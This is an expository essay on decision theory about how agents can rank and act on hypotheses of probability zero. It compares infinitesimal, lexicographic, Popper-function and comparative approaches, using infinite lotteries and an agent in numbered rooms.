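# Acting on hypotheses of probability zero: infinitesimal and comparative probabilities in decision theory

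## Why would an agent need to rank hypotheses that have probability zero?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that bears on the outcome. The standard version uses probabilities that are real numbers between 0 and 1. In rare cases, a hypothesis has probability zero even though the agent cannot rule it out. Standard probabilities cannot rank such hypotheses against one another or above the impossible, which also has probability zero. Philosophers and economists have proposed ranking them with infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n), ordered lists of probability functions, conditional probabilities taken as basic, or an ordering without numbers.

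### Credence, expected utility and partitions

An agent's credence in a proposition is its degree of belief that the proposition is true. On the betting account, it is the price the agent considers fair for a bet that pays 1 unit if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. For example, an agent with credence 1/6 that a die will land on six would consider £1 a fair price for a ticket that pays £6 if it does. *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (Hájek, 2003) credits this account to the probabilist Bruno de Finetti.

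To find the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the value of each outcome by its credence in that outcome and adds up the results. Suppose a ticket costs £1 and pays £12 if a fair die lands on six, and measure utility in pounds. The agent gains £11 with probability 1/6 and loses £1 with probability 5/6, so buying is worth £1 on average and the agent should buy.

The conditional probability of A given B is usually calculated as a ratio: P(A given B) = P(A and B) / P(B). If the agent learns that the die landed above three, its credence that the number is even becomes 2/6 divided by 3/6, or 2/3.

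A partition divides all the possibilities into cells, exactly one of which is actual. For example, "three or below" and "above three" partition the die's outcomes. The probability of an even number is 1/3 in the low cell and 2/3 in the high one. Each cell has probability 1/2, so the weighted average is 1/2, which is also the overall probability of an even number. The weighted average always equals the overall probability when there are finitely many cells.

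### Possible, with probability zero

Suppose a dart will hit a square board, and the agent's credence that it lands in any region is proportional to the region's area. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, considers the proposition that the centre of the dart lands exactly on the vertical line that halves the board. That line lies inside a strip one tenth as wide as the board, so the probability is at most 1/10. The same argument with narrower strips shows that it is at most 1/n for every positive integer n. No positive real number is that small, so if the probability is a real number, it is zero. But the dart could land on the line. If it couldn't, then by the same reasoning it couldn't land on any other vertical line either.

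The same result holds for a fair coin tossed forever. The probability that it lands heads every time is at most (1/2)^n for every n, so it is zero. Every other infinite sequence of heads and tails also has probability zero. As Hájek points out, anyone who thinks the all-heads sequence cannot happen because its probability is zero should think that no sequence can happen.

Hypotheses with probability zero are common when there are enough possibilities. Among hypotheses that exclude one another, at most two can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and at most n can have 1/n or more. Every hypothesis with a positive real probability belongs to at least one of these finite groups, so we could number them all 1, 2, 3 and so on. There are too many points on a line to number this way, so nearly all of them must have probability zero, or no probability at all.

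Easwaran argues that a rational agent could have credences about a dart with an infinitely sharp centre, even if no real dart has one, and that a theory of credence ought to allow for this. That seems right, but a fair infinite lottery is an example that needs no sharp points. Someone draws one ticket from infinitely many, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, without favouring any of them. If ticket 7 had a probability of one in a million, the other tickets would have to have the same probability, and the first two million would have a total probability of 2, which is impossible. The same argument rules out every positive real number, however small, so each ticket has probability zero.

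*Infinitesimal Probabilities* by Wenmackers reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. It starts with a fair lottery on n tickets, where each ticket has a 1/n probability of winning. As n grows, the probability that any given ticket wins approaches zero, while the probability that the winning number is even approaches 1/2.

The lottery violates countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a countable union of exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Some ticket is certain to win, but an endless sum of zeros is zero. Countable additivity is part of the standard axioms that Andrei Kolmogorov gave in 1933, and someone who keeps it can say that a rational agent never treats infinitely many tickets as equally likely. But Easwaran shows in *Conditional Probabilities* that, under this rule, for any level of confidence short of certainty, the agent must be at least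 that confident that the winner is in some finite set of tickets. The agent has to be 99 per cent sure, for example, that the winning number is below some particular N, and nothing in the description of the lottery supports that. De Finetti gave up the rule. Kolmogorov himself, in a passage that Wenmackers quotes, said that he was adopting it "arbitrarily", though Easwaran still thinks it is the most useful assumption for probability theory in general. The question remains open, but an agent with no reason to favour any ticket cannot both obey the rule and follow its evidence.

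### An agent in a numbered room

An agent might know that it is one of infinitely many indistinguishable agents, each in its own room in a row numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If it cannot see its room number and has no reason to favour any room, its credences match those for a fair infinite lottery, with rooms for tickets, and "I am in room 7" is a rare hypothesis. It is also a self-locating hypothesis, which concerns who, where or when the agent is rather than what the world is like. The agent could know every fact about the building and still not know which room it is in. Some cosmological models have infinitely many observers and so raise this kind of uncertainty.

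Suppose an agent is offered a free ticket that pays £100 if the agent is in room 7 and nothing otherwise. If room 7 has probability zero, the expected value of taking the ticket is 0 × £100 + 1 × £0 = £0, the same as refusing it, so the standard theory permits the agent to refuse. But taking the ticket weakly dominates refusing it, meaning that it does at least as well in every room and better in one. Raising the prize to a million pounds or extending the ticket to cover rooms 7 to 7,000 would plainly make it better, but its expected value would still be zero.

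Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice under Uncertainty*, count the lack of admissibility among the failings of standard expected utility theory. Admissibility requires that an agent never choose a weakly dominated act.

Taken alone, this is a fairly mild failing. If the ticket cost a penny, the agent would be right to refuse it, because £100 multiplied by a probability smaller than 1/n for every n is less than a penny. As long as the prizes are finite, ranking rare hypotheses changes what the agent does only when its options are otherwise tied, and mishandling those ties would seldom leave it much worse off.

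The second gap is more serious because real money is at stake. Suppose the agent learns that it is in room 7 or room 8. The ratio formula gives its new credence in room 7 as the probability of room 7 divided by the probability of "room 7 or room 8". That is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If someone then offers the agent the £100 ticket for £40, a credence of 1/2 in room 7 would make the ticket worth £50, and buying it would gain £10 on average. Without a credence, the agent can't calculate the ticket's expected utility. Blume and colleagues list this problem alongside the first, noting that the usual definition of conditional probability applies only where the condition has positive probability.

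Hájek gives the example of a dart that lands somewhere between 0 and 1. Given that it landed on either 1/4 or 3/4, the probability that it landed on 1/4 surely ought to be 1/2. The ratio formula for conditional probability can't give this answer, because the condition has probability zero. He adds that the formula can't even give the probability of a probability-zero proposition given itself, which should be 1.

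Someone could object that intuitions about infinity are not worth much. Hájek responds that Kolmogorov's more elaborate theory of conditional probability gives the intuitive 1/2 for the dart. This helps less with the rooms, since they violate countable additivity, which the theory assumes. But in a building with n rooms, where n is at least 8, the probability of room 7 given "7 or 8" is 1/n divided by 2/n, which is 1/2 however large n is. It would be odd if this probability became undefined only when there were infinitely many rooms.

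Suppose a second agent has some reason to think room 8 is twice as likely as any other single room. In a building of n rooms, it gives room 8 a probability of 2/(n+1) and each other room 1/(n+1). As n grows, all of these probabilities shrink to zero, and the probability of being in an even-numbered room still approaches 1/2. Every group of rooms whose probability approaches a limit has the same limit as it does for the first agent, so the two agents end up with identical real-valued credences. Yet when both learn that they are in room 7 or room 8, the first should have credence 1/2 in room 7 and the second 1/3. The first should pay £40 for the ticket, and the second should refuse, because the ticket is worth only about £33 to it. The agents disagreed about the relative likelihood of the two rooms from the start, but their real-valued credences cannot represent this because both assign zero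 to every room. Wenmackers makes a related complaint about lotteries in which the even tickets are collectively twice as likely as the odd ones, where each single ticket again ends up with probability zero.

### Regularity

The most direct remedy is to require that every possibility receive more than zero probability. This requirement is called regularity. Its defenders disagree about which possibilities count, and Tang, in *Regularity Reformulated*, distinguishes versions for logical possibility, metaphysical possibility, compatibility with the agent's knowledge, and compatibility with its beliefs. For the agent in its room, the relevant possibilities are those it is not certain are false, which is also how Easwaran understands the requirement.

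Giving room 7 a positive credence is appealing for three reasons. Credence ought to match evidence, and the agent has no conclusive evidence against room 7. Zero credence also looks dogmatic, because under the ratio formula it stays at zero whatever evidence of positive probability the agent receives. Finally, *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, gives an argument from betting. It assumes that an agent may buy or sell a bet at a price equal to its credence times the stake, a premise people already use to argue that credences must obey the probability axioms. An agent with zero credence in room 7 may therefore sell the £100 ticket for nothing, which means it can lose £100 and cannot gain anything.

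If infinitely many rooms are equally likely, real-valued probabilities cannot satisfy regularity. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and David Lewis concluded in 1980 that credences should be able to take infinitesimal values.

Easwaran thinks this is an overreaction. The betting argument for regularity works only if the agent must regard a bet as fair when its price exactly equals credence times stake. Suppose instead that the agent considers a bet good to buy below that price and good to sell above it, and that the theory leaves open what to do at the price itself. The usual argument for the probability axioms still works, because anyone who can guarantee the agent a loss at the exact prices can still do so after adjusting them slightly in the agent's favor. But the argument for regularity fails, because at the exact price the agent can break the tie by looking at the possibilities themselves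 and seeing that selling the ticket loses money in some room and makes money in none.

Infinitesimals also do little to prevent dogmatism, and this is Easwaran's strongest point. Suppose the agent learns that its room number is even. A credence of zero in room 8 stays zero, while an infinitesimal credence roughly doubles but is still smaller than 1/n for every n. On either view, the agent starts to take room 8 seriously only when it learns something that was itself extremely unlikely, such as that it is in room 7 or 8.

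I would be a mistake to conclude that the agent can do without a ranking.

Comparing the possibilities directly settles what to do with the free ticket, but it does not give a credence to an agent that has narrowed the possibilities to room 7 or room 8. Easwaran gets that credence from conditional credences that are defined even when the condition has probability zero, and he notes that these also give an ordering. One proposition is more likely than another if it has the higher probability given that at least one of the two is true. By that test, room 7 ties with room 8, "room 7 or room 8" is more likely than room 9 by 2/3 to 1/3, and room 7 is more likely than any contradiction by 1 to 0. Since this ranks hypotheses of probability zero without using infinitesimals, the dispute over regularity is largely about what form the ranking should take.

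It is less clear how an agent should use a ranking once it has one. It needs a rule for choosing between acts, which says among other things when a slight advantage in room 7 may outweigh something else. Its preferences might also be inconsistent. With the die, the overall probability was an average of the probabilities in the cells, so an act that is better in every cell has to be better overall. There is no such average for the rooms, because each has a weight of zero and the weights add up to zero. The agent might then prefer one act given each room and the other act overall, or change its preference when it groups the same possibilities differently. The problem may be more serious outside the room example, if an agent can also give probability zero to its own future choices or goals without being able to rule them out.

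## What formal systems rank such hypotheses, and do they agree?

Three numerical systems are candidates for assigning the agent a credence that it is in room 7 after it learns that it is in room 7 or room 8. One adds infinitesimals to the real numbers, another uses an ordered list of ordinary probability functions, and a third starts from conditional probabilities. The case is hard for all three because there are infinitely many rooms and the agent has no reason to favour any.

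### Infinitesimal probabilities

The simplest version adds a single infinitesimal, ε, to the real numbers, along with everything that ordinary arithmetic can produce from it, such as 2ε, ε² and 1 − 3ε. Hammond (1992) recommends this number system for decision theory in *Elementary Non-Archimedean Representations of Probability for Decision Theory and Games*. One number in the system is larger than another if it is larger when ε is replaced with any small enough positive real number. So 2ε is larger than ε, ε is larger than 1,000ε², and every positive real number is larger than 1,000ε.

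The computer scientist Halpern, in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, uses these numbers for a random draw from the whole numbers, which has the same structure as the rooms. A group of k rooms gets probability kε, and a group that leaves out only k rooms gets 1 − kε. Room 7 therefore has probability ε and "room 7 or room 8" has 2ε. The ratio formula now works:

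P(room 7 given room 7 or 8) = ε / 2ε = 1/2

The second agent thinks room 8 is twice as likely as any other room and gives it probability 2ε, so that agent's answer is ε / 3ε = 1/3. Infinitesimal probabilities can therefore represent a difference between the two agents that real-valued probabilities could not.

This version gives no probability to "I am in an even-numbered room", because that group is infinite and also leaves out infinitely many rooms. Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers (2011), in *Non-Archimedean Probability*, developed a theory, known as NAP, that covers every group of rooms. It has five axioms:

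- Every set of possibilities has a probability, taken from an ordered number system that contains the real numbers and may contain infinitesimals.
- No probability is negative.
- A set has probability 1 if and only if it contains every possibility.
- The probability that one of two exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities.
- Conditional on any finite, non-empty set, every probability is a real number. These conditional probabilities fix the unconditional ones, through an operation that preserves sums and products.

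Regularity follows from the third and fourth axioms. If "I am in room 7" had probability zero, "I am in some other room" would have probability 1 even though it doesn't include every possibility. If the rooms are also equally likely, each must have an infinitesimal probability, because equal positive real probabilities would add up to more than 1.

The fifth axiom plays the role that countable additivity plays in Kolmogorov's theory. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (Brickhill and Horsten, 2018) explains how to build an operation that satisfies it. The construction starts with finite samples of the building, where the nth sample contains rooms 1 to n. Within a sample, the probability of a group is the fraction of the sampled rooms that belong to it. For room 7, these fractions are 0 in the first six samples and then 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and so on.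 The ordinary limit of this sequence is zero, but the construction keeps the whole sequence and treats it as a number.

Let H be the number that comes from the sequence 1, 2, 3, and so on. H is infinite because its sequence eventually passes every whole number. We add, multiply and divide these numbers term by term. From the seventh term on, the sequence for room 7 is the same as the sequence for 1/H, so room 7 has probability 1/H. "Room 7 or room 8" has probability 2/H, and the conditional probability is again exactly 1/2.

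The construction also needs a rule for when two sequences count as the same number. The rule can ignore differences in finitely many terms, but that doesn't settle cases like 0, 1, 0, 1, … . Multiply this sequence by 1, 0, 1, 0, … and every term is zero. In a number system that allows division, a product is zero only if one of the numbers multiplied is zero, so the rule must make one of these sequences equal zero by counting either the odd positions or the even ones. A free ultrafilter makes every such choice. It is a collection of sets of positions that contains, for every set, either that set or its complement. It contains no finite set, and it contains the overlap of any two of its members and every set that includes one of its members. Two sequences are the same number if the set of positions where they agree is in the ultrafilter. The resulting numbers are called hyperreals.

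An ordinary infinite sum fails for infinitesimals, just as it does for zeros. The running totals ε, 2ε, 3ε, ... stay below every positive real number, and Halpern notes that they have no least upper bound, so they have no limit. NAP instead gives each room a weight of 1, totals the weights within each finite sample, and treats the sequence of totals as a number. The total is 2 for "room 7 or room 8" and H for the whole building. The probability of a group is its total divided by the building's total, so the probability that the agent is in some room is H/H, which is 1. For the second agent, room 8 has weight 2 and the building's total is H + 1, so room 8 has probability 2/(H + 1). This has the same form as the 2/(n + 1) that the agent gave room 8 in a building of n rooms.

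The weights must be positive real numbers, so NAP cannot make one room infinitely more likely than another. The agent with the numbered rooms does not need it to, but other agents might.

### Lexicographic probability systems

A lexicographic probability system is an ordered list of real-valued probability functions. To compare two hypotheses, the agent uses the first function that gives them different probabilities, just as a dictionary orders two words by the first letter that differs. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel also gave a rule for learning. The agent deletes every function that gives zero probability to what it has learned and applies the ratio formula to each of the others.

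Suppose a building has a lobby and eight rooms. The agent is certain, to within an infinitesimal, that it is in the lobby, and has no reason to favour any room if it is wrong. The agent's first probability function gives the lobby probability 1, and its second gives each room 1/8. The list of values for room 7 is therefore (0, 1/8), and the list for "room 7 or room 8" is (0, 1/4). If the agent learns that it is in one of these two rooms, it can't use the first function, which gives that event probability 0. It uses the second, which gives room 7 a probability of 1/8 divided by 1/4, or 1/2.

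With infinitely many rooms, this stops working. Halpern proves it with an example he credits to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. The probability of room 7 given "room 7 or room 8" must be 1/2, and the same goes for every other pair of rooms. The first function in the list that gives any room a positive probability must therefore give every room the same positive probability, but no real-valued probability function can do that for infinitely many rooms. Even an infinitely long list does not help, because the problem arises within a single function.

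The agent's second function could instead, for example, give room 1 a probability of 1/2, room 2 a probability of 1/4, and so on, halving each time. Every room would then rank above the impossible. But room 7 would have probability 1/128 and room 8 would have 1/256, so if the agent learned that it was in one of these two rooms, it would have credence 2/3 in room 7, with no evidence to justify that.

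A better repair is to drop the requirement that the later functions be probability functions. The mathematician Alfréd Rényi studied these more general lists in the 1950s. The second entry could simply count rooms, giving 1 to room 7, 2 to "room 7 or room 8" and infinity to the whole building. The ratio for room 7 is then 1/2, as it should be. But the second entry no longer describes a state of opinion that the agent could fall back on if the first turned out to be wrong, which was part of the appeal of using a list.

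### Popper functions and comparative orderings

A Popper function takes two propositions and returns a real number between 0 and 1, which is the probability of the first given the second. Nothing defines this number as a ratio of unconditional probabilities. Brickhill and Horsten list four axioms. Every proposition has probability 1 given itself. Given any proposition that the function does not treat as impossible, the probabilities of all propositions obey the usual rules for finitely many events. Two conditions that are certain given each other are interchangeable. The remaining axiom is a multiplication rule:

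P(A and B given D) = P(A given D) × P(B given A and D)

The unconditional probability of a proposition is its probability given something that is certain to be true.

For the numbered rooms, Halpern describes a Popper function that covers every group that is finite or leaves out only finitely many rooms. If the condition is a finite group, the probability of a hypothesis is the fraction of its rooms that fit the hypothesis. For example, the probability of room 7 given "room 7 or room 8" is 1/2. If the condition leaves out only finitely many rooms, every finite group has probability 0.

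The multiplication rule shows why the conditional probability has to be basic here. Given that the agent is in one of the first ten rooms, the rule requires that 1/10 = 2/10 × 1/2, and the agent could work out the 1/2 from the other two numbers. Given only that it is somewhere in the building, the rule requires that 0 = 0 × 1/2. This equation would also hold with 1/3 in place of 1/2, so the agent has to supply the conditional probability directly.

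Brickhill and Horsten worry that without countable additivity, the probability of an infinite group might be unrelated to the probabilities of its members, and that it's not obvious every function satisfying the axioms should count as a probability. They hoped to remove this worry by showing that Popper functions correspond closely to NAP functions, in which the probability of a group does depend on its members.

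A comparative ordering uses no numbers, only judgements that one proposition is at least as likely as another. The usual requirements are that the agent can compare any two propositions, that the comparisons are transitive, that nothing is less likely than a contradiction, and that a certainty is more likely than a contradiction. A further requirement is that a comparison stays the same when a possibility incompatible with both sides is added to each. For the rooms, Halpern suggests that the agent should prefer to bet on the larger of two finite groups, and on a group that leaves out finitely many rooms over any finite group. If two groups each leave out finitely many rooms, the agent should prefer the one that leaves out fewer. For single rooms and pairs of rooms, this agrees with the ordering that Easwaran gets from conditional credences. A comparative ordering can still represent some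 ratios. For the second agent, room 8 is exactly as likely as "room 7 or room 9", because it is twice as likely as either room alone.

### Translating between the systems

When there are finitely many possibilities, the systems match well. This is how each of them represents the agent in the building with a lobby and eight rooms:

| System | Lobby | Room 7 | Room 7 or 8 | Room 7 given 7 or 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
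| Infinitesimal | 1 − ε | ε/8 | ε/4 | 1/2 |
| Lexicographic | (1, 0) | (0, 1/8) | (0, 1/4) | 1/2 |
| Popper | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Hammond proves that, on a finite set, conditional probabilities defined for every non-empty condition are equivalent to lexicographic systems in which each possibility has positive probability at exactly one level. Each conditional probability is a ratio of probabilities at the first level that gives the condition positive probability. Conversely, the levels can be recovered by comparing the possibilities in pairs. The first level contains every possibility that is not infinitely less likely than some other, the second contains every possibility that passes the same test among those that remain, and so on. In the example, the lobby is in the first level and the eight rooms are in the second. Hammond makes these comparisons with the logarithms of the likelihood ratios,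 which can be infinite. The logarithm is 0 for room 7 against room 8, because the ratio is 1, and plus infinity for the lobby against room 7.

If a possibility can appear at more than one level, the lists can represent more than a Popper function can. Suppose the only rooms are 7 and 8, and the first function gives each probability 1/2 while the second gives room 7 probability 1. Halpern points out that an agent with this list prefers a £100 ticket on room 7 to a £100 ticket on room 8, but switches to room 8 if its prize goes up by a penny. In infinitesimal terms, room 7 has probability 1/2 + ε. No Popper function can represent this, because its values are real numbers and the nearest real number to 1/2 + ε is 1/2.

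Infinitesimals can match these lists if there are finitely many possibilities. Halpern counts two representations as equivalent if they rank all real-valued gambles in the same order by expected value. A list of three functions is equivalent to the sum of 1 − ε − ε² times the first, ε times the second and ε² times the third. The order of the gambles is the same whichever infinitesimal ε is.

Halpern's test compares one set of gambles at a time. Hammond thinks that decision theory needs more, because agents often combine independent risks. Suppose two machines fail independently, each with a probability that is zero in real numbers, and we want to know how likely it is that the first machine failed, given that exactly one did. The separate conditional probabilities for each machine specify only that it works with probability 1 and fails with probability 0, and Hammond shows that they are compatible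 with any answer from 0 to 1. But if the first machine fails with probability ε and the second with probability 3ε, multiplication gives an answer infinitely close to 1/4. He concludes that neither lists nor conditional probabilities are rich enough for decision trees and games, and that infinitesimals are needed. This is a good reason to prefer infinitesimals only if the agent has grounds for saying that one failure is three times as likely as the other.

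Several of the equivalences fail for infinite sets. Halpern reports a 1986 theorem by Wolfgang Spohn that Popper functions still match lexicographic systems if both are countably additive and each later function in the list covers possibilities to which the earlier ones gave probability zero. The fair infinite lottery is not countably additive, so the numbered rooms have a Popper function but no matching list. Halpern adds a second counterexample, in which each room is infinitely more likely than the one before it. A list would have to place room 8 before room 7, room 9 before room 8, and so on, so it could have no first entry.

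Infinitesimals are strictly more general than lists in the infinite case. Halpern proves that every list has an equivalent infinitesimal probability function, but the function that gives each numbered room ε has no equivalent list. Requiring countable additivity does not change this. He constructs a countably additive function with values 1/2 + ε, 1/4 − ε, 1/8 + ε/2, 1/16 − ε/2 and so on, and shows that no list ranks gambles in the same way.

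Rounding every conditional probability in an infinitesimal system to the nearest real number produces a Popper function. The philosopher Vann McGee proved in 1994 that every Popper function arises this way, and concluded that the two approaches "amount to the same thing". Halpern disagrees, because rounding removes differences that can break ties between bets, such as the one between 1/2 + ε and 1/2. He is right that the approaches differ for an agent making decisions, but if the prizes are finite and the bets depend on finitely many outcomes, they differ only on bets that tie after rounding.

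Brickhill and Horsten strengthen McGee's theorem by using NAP functions, which obey a rule for infinite sums, whereas McGee's infinitesimal functions need not obey any. They prove that every Popper function has a NAP function infinitely close to it, and that every regular NAP function has a Popper function infinitely close to it.

Matching a Popper function in NAP may require changing the set of possibilities. Suppose a Popper function gives room 7 a probability of 0 given "room 7 or room 8", because room 8 is infinitely more likely. NAP cannot represent this directly, since its weights are real numbers. Brickhill and Horsten represent each room by infinitely many points and choose the finite samples so that the number of points for room 8 is always greater than the square of the number for room 7. As the samples grow, room 7's share of the points becomes smaller than any positive fraction.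 The translation gets the conditional probabilities right, but it adds points that correspond to nothing the agent was uncertain about.

Their second theorem shows that the order of the probabilities in a NAP function with equal weights is always lexicographic. Each probability can be written as a leading term plus a sequence of corrections, possibly infinitely many, each much smaller than the one before. The first term where two probabilities differ determines which is larger. This is consistent with Halpern's proof that no list fits the rooms, because every entry in Halpern's lists is a probability function. In Brickhill and Horsten's expansion, every room has coefficient 1 at the level of 1/H. These coefficients count rooms, as Rényi's second entry did, and their total is not 1, so they do not form a probability function.

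Brickhill and Horsten conclude that the three systems are "in a good sense interchangeable", and that someone who trusts one of them has reason to trust the others. That seems right for the credence the agent needs after learning "room 7 or room 8", apart from the restriction on lists. It does not mean that the systems always recommend the same choice.

### Is the choice of infinitesimals arbitrary?

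The probability that the agent is in an even-numbered room depends on the ultrafilter. In the sample of rooms 1 to n, the fraction of even-numbered rooms is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on. It is exactly 1/2 when n is even and slightly less when n is odd. If the ultrafilter contains the set of even positions, the probability is exactly 1/2. If it contains the set of odd positions, the probability is 1/2 − 1/(2H), and the agent is more likely to be in an odd-numbered room by the probability of one room.

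Nothing the agent knows about the building favours one ultrafilter over the other. The order of sampling is also a choice. If the samples add rooms in the order 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5 and so on, an ultrafilter that contains the set of odd positions puts the even-numbered rooms ahead instead. Brickhill and Horsten acknowledge that NAP probabilities depend on the ultrafilter, and note that ordinary infinite sums do not.

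In Easwaran's version of the objection, hyperreal numbers have far more structure than an agent's credences can have, so some differences between hyperreal probabilities correspond to no difference in what anyone believes. On his view, hyperreals may be useful in mathematical models, but an accurate description of an agent's credences would not contain them. He and Hájek also complain that nobody can specify which system of hyperreals the agent is supposed to be using.

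In *Underdetermination of Infinitesimal Probabilities*, Alexander Pruss (2021) thinks this last complaint is mistaken, because mathematicians can define a particular system of hyperreals, but he argues that the arbitrariness remains. Any probability function with infinitesimal values has rivals that share its intuitive features and use different infinitesimals. For example, one can split every probability into the nearest real number and an infinitesimal remainder, then double the remainder. Room 7's probability goes from 1/H to 2/H. The probabilities still add up correctly for finitely many events, the whole building still has probability 1, and every comparison between hypotheses stays the same. Room 7 still has probability 1/2 given "room 7 or room 8". Anyone who holds that 1/H is the right credence therefore has to explain why 2/H is wrong.

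NAP's rule for infinite sums provides a partial answer. Once the samples, weights and ultrafilter are fixed, the rule allows only one value for each probability, and for room 7 that value is 1/H. An agent who accepts the rule therefore has a reason to reject the doubled function, but that reason depends on the ultrafilter, which is as arbitrary as before.

Benci and colleagues do not expect probability axioms to settle everything. They note that their first four axioms leave the number system unspecified, and they find this unsurprising because the same can happen in Kolmogorov's theory, where it causes no trouble because the real numbers contain every value that anyone needs. The same reply could be made about the ultrafilter, since Kolmogorov's axioms do not determine an agent's credence in rain tomorrow, and few people object to that. This answers anyone who expects the axioms alone to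 pick out a single function. It helps the agent in the building less, because an agent can look for evidence about rain, but no evidence could favour one ultrafilter over another.

Whether this arbitrariness can alter a choice depends on its kind. Pruss's doubling cannot alter a choice between acts that have finitely many possible outcomes with finite values. It doubles the infinitesimal part of every expected utility and leaves the real part unchanged, so the better act remains better. The exact size of the infinitesimal would matter only if the prizes could be infinite.

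The choice of ultrafilter can affect a decision between two £100 tickets, one on the even-numbered rooms and one on the odd-numbered rooms. One ultrafilter makes the tickets equally good, and the other makes the odd-numbered ticket better by £100/H. Adding a penny to the even-numbered prize outweighs this difference, so the agent risks little whichever ultrafilter it uses.

A worse case is a ticket that pays £100 if the agent's room number has an odd number of digits. This is true of 9 of the first 99 rooms (about 9 per cent), 909 of the first 999 (about 91 per cent) and 909 of the first 9,999 (about 9 per cent again), and the share keeps swinging in this way however large the sample becomes. Some ultrafilters give the hypothesis a probability infinitely close to 1/11, which makes the ticket worth about £9, and others give it a probability infinitely close to 10/11, which makes the ticket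 worth about £91. Whether an agent would buy the ticket for £50 therefore depends on which ultrafilter it uses, and it has no reason to choose one over the other.

This problem comes from requiring a probability for every group of rooms, not from using infinitesimals. If the agent rounded all its probabilities to the nearest real number, the ticket would still be worth £9 or £91, and a Popper function that covered every group would face the same problem. Halpern's simpler system avoids it by giving probabilities only to groups that are finite or leave out finitely many rooms, but that system can't value the ticket. The agent could instead consider every ultrafilter and rely only on what holds under all of them. With the samples taken in numerical order, room 7 then has probability 1/2 given "room 7 or room 8", and adding a room to a ticket makes it better. But whether to pay £50 for the ticket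 on an odd number of digits depends on the ultrafilter, so the agent would have no verdict on it.

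## How does an agent with infinitesimal probabilities choose?

An agent that uses a lexicographic probability system can calculate a list of expected utilities for each act, one for each probability function in the system, in order. It then picks whichever of two acts has the higher value at the first entry where their lists differ. This rule is called lexicographic expected utility.

Suppose the agent's first function gives an ordinary hypothesis probability 1 and its second gives a rare hypothesis probability 1. Acts A and B both yield 10 units of utility if the ordinary hypothesis is true. If the rare hypothesis is true, A yields 0 and B yields 1. A third act, A+, is the same as A except that it yields 10.0001 if the ordinary hypothesis is true.

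| Act | Ordinary hypothesis true | Rare hypothesis true | List of expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | (10, 0) |
| B | 10 | 1 | (10, 1) |
| A+ | 10.0001 | 0 | (10.0001, 0) |

The agent chooses B over A because they tie on the first entry and B is higher on the second. It chooses A+ over B because A+ is higher on the first entry, so it never compares the second. It would still choose A+ even if B yielded a trillion under the rare hypothesis.

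An agent with infinitesimal probabilities can maximize expected value as usual. It gives the rare hypothesis an infinitesimal probability ε and the ordinary one 1 − ε. A is then worth 10 − 10ε and B is worth 10 − 9ε, so the agent chooses B, which is better by ε. If B instead yields x under the rare hypothesis, A+ is worth more than B by 0.0001 − (x + 0.0001)ε, which is positive for every finite x.

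Oddly, there may be no payoff that makes the agent indifferent between two bets. Blume and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks a die will land on a face but does not entirely rule out an edge. One bet pays $v if the die lands on face 1, and the other pays $1 if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. She prefers the first bet if v is more than 1 and the second if v is 1 or less.

### Which axioms lead to this rule?

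Blume and colleagues derive the rule from axioms about preferences. They assume finitely many states, and an act assigns each state a lottery with known odds over prizes. They start from five standard axioms:

- Order: the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
- Independence: if the agent prefers x to y, it also prefers a lottery between x and z to a lottery between y and z with the same odds.
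- Nontriviality: the agent prefers some act to some other act.
- The Archimedean property: if the agent prefers x to y and y to z, then some lottery between x and z is better than y and another is worse than y.
- State independence: the agent ranks prizes in the same way given any state, leaving aside states that never affect its preferences.

To find the agent's preference between two acts given a state or event, we make the acts identical everywhere else and ask which one the agent prefers. Independence guarantees that the answer doesn't depend on which outcomes the acts share elsewhere.

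Together, these axioms imply ordinary expected utility with a single real-valued probability function. The agent in the table violates the Archimedean property. It prefers A+ to B and B to A, so the property requires some lottery between A+ and A to be worse than B. But a lottery that gives A+ with probability p has a first entry of 10 + 0.0001p, which is more than 10 unless p is zero, so even a one-in-a-billion chance of A+ makes the lottery better than B.

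Blume and colleagues therefore require the Archimedean property only for preferences given a single state. Within a state, the agent still trades prizes against one another at finite rates, so its utilities are real numbers, but it need not trade at finite rates across states. They prove that the weakened axioms hold exactly when preferences follow lexicographic expected utility, with one utility function for all levels and at most as many levels as states.

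The agent's choices determine the first probability function uniquely, but not the later ones. The second function in the table could instead give each hypothesis probability 1/2 without changing any choice. The agent consults it only when two acts tie under the ordinary hypothesis, and then only the rare hypothesis can break the tie.

The axioms so far allow the agent to ignore some possibilities. The person betting on the die might give landing on a corner probability zero at every level, and then no prize for that outcome would affect her choice. Blume and colleagues rule this out by extending state independence to every state. Since the agent prefers some prizes to others, it must do so given each state, so each state must have positive probability at some level.

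They could have made this change and kept the full Archimedean property. Every state would then have a positive real probability. They reject this as too restrictive, because a player in a game could never be certain of what the other players will do.

With the strengthened axiom, the agent never chooses a weakly dominated act. If one act weakly dominates another and does better in state s, its expected utility is at least as high at every level, and strictly higher at the first level that gives s positive probability. The agent must therefore prefer it. In the building with a lobby and eight rooms, for example, the agent takes a free ticket on room 7.

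The agent also has definite preferences given any event, including one with probability zero at the first level. Suppose it considers a plan to buy a ticket if it learns that it is in room 7 or room 8. The ticket costs £40 and pays £100 in room 7. At the first level the agent is certain to be in the lobby, so the plan is worth nothing. At the second level it gains £60 with probability 1/8 and loses £40 with probability 1/8, so the plan is worth £2.50. The plan's list is (0, 2.5) and the list for doing nothing is (0, 0), so the agent prefers the plan. If it then learns that it is in one of the two rooms, it divides £2.50 by the event's second-level probability, 1/4, and values the purchase at £10. Dividing by a positive number cannot reverse a comparison, so the agent still wants to carry out its plan.

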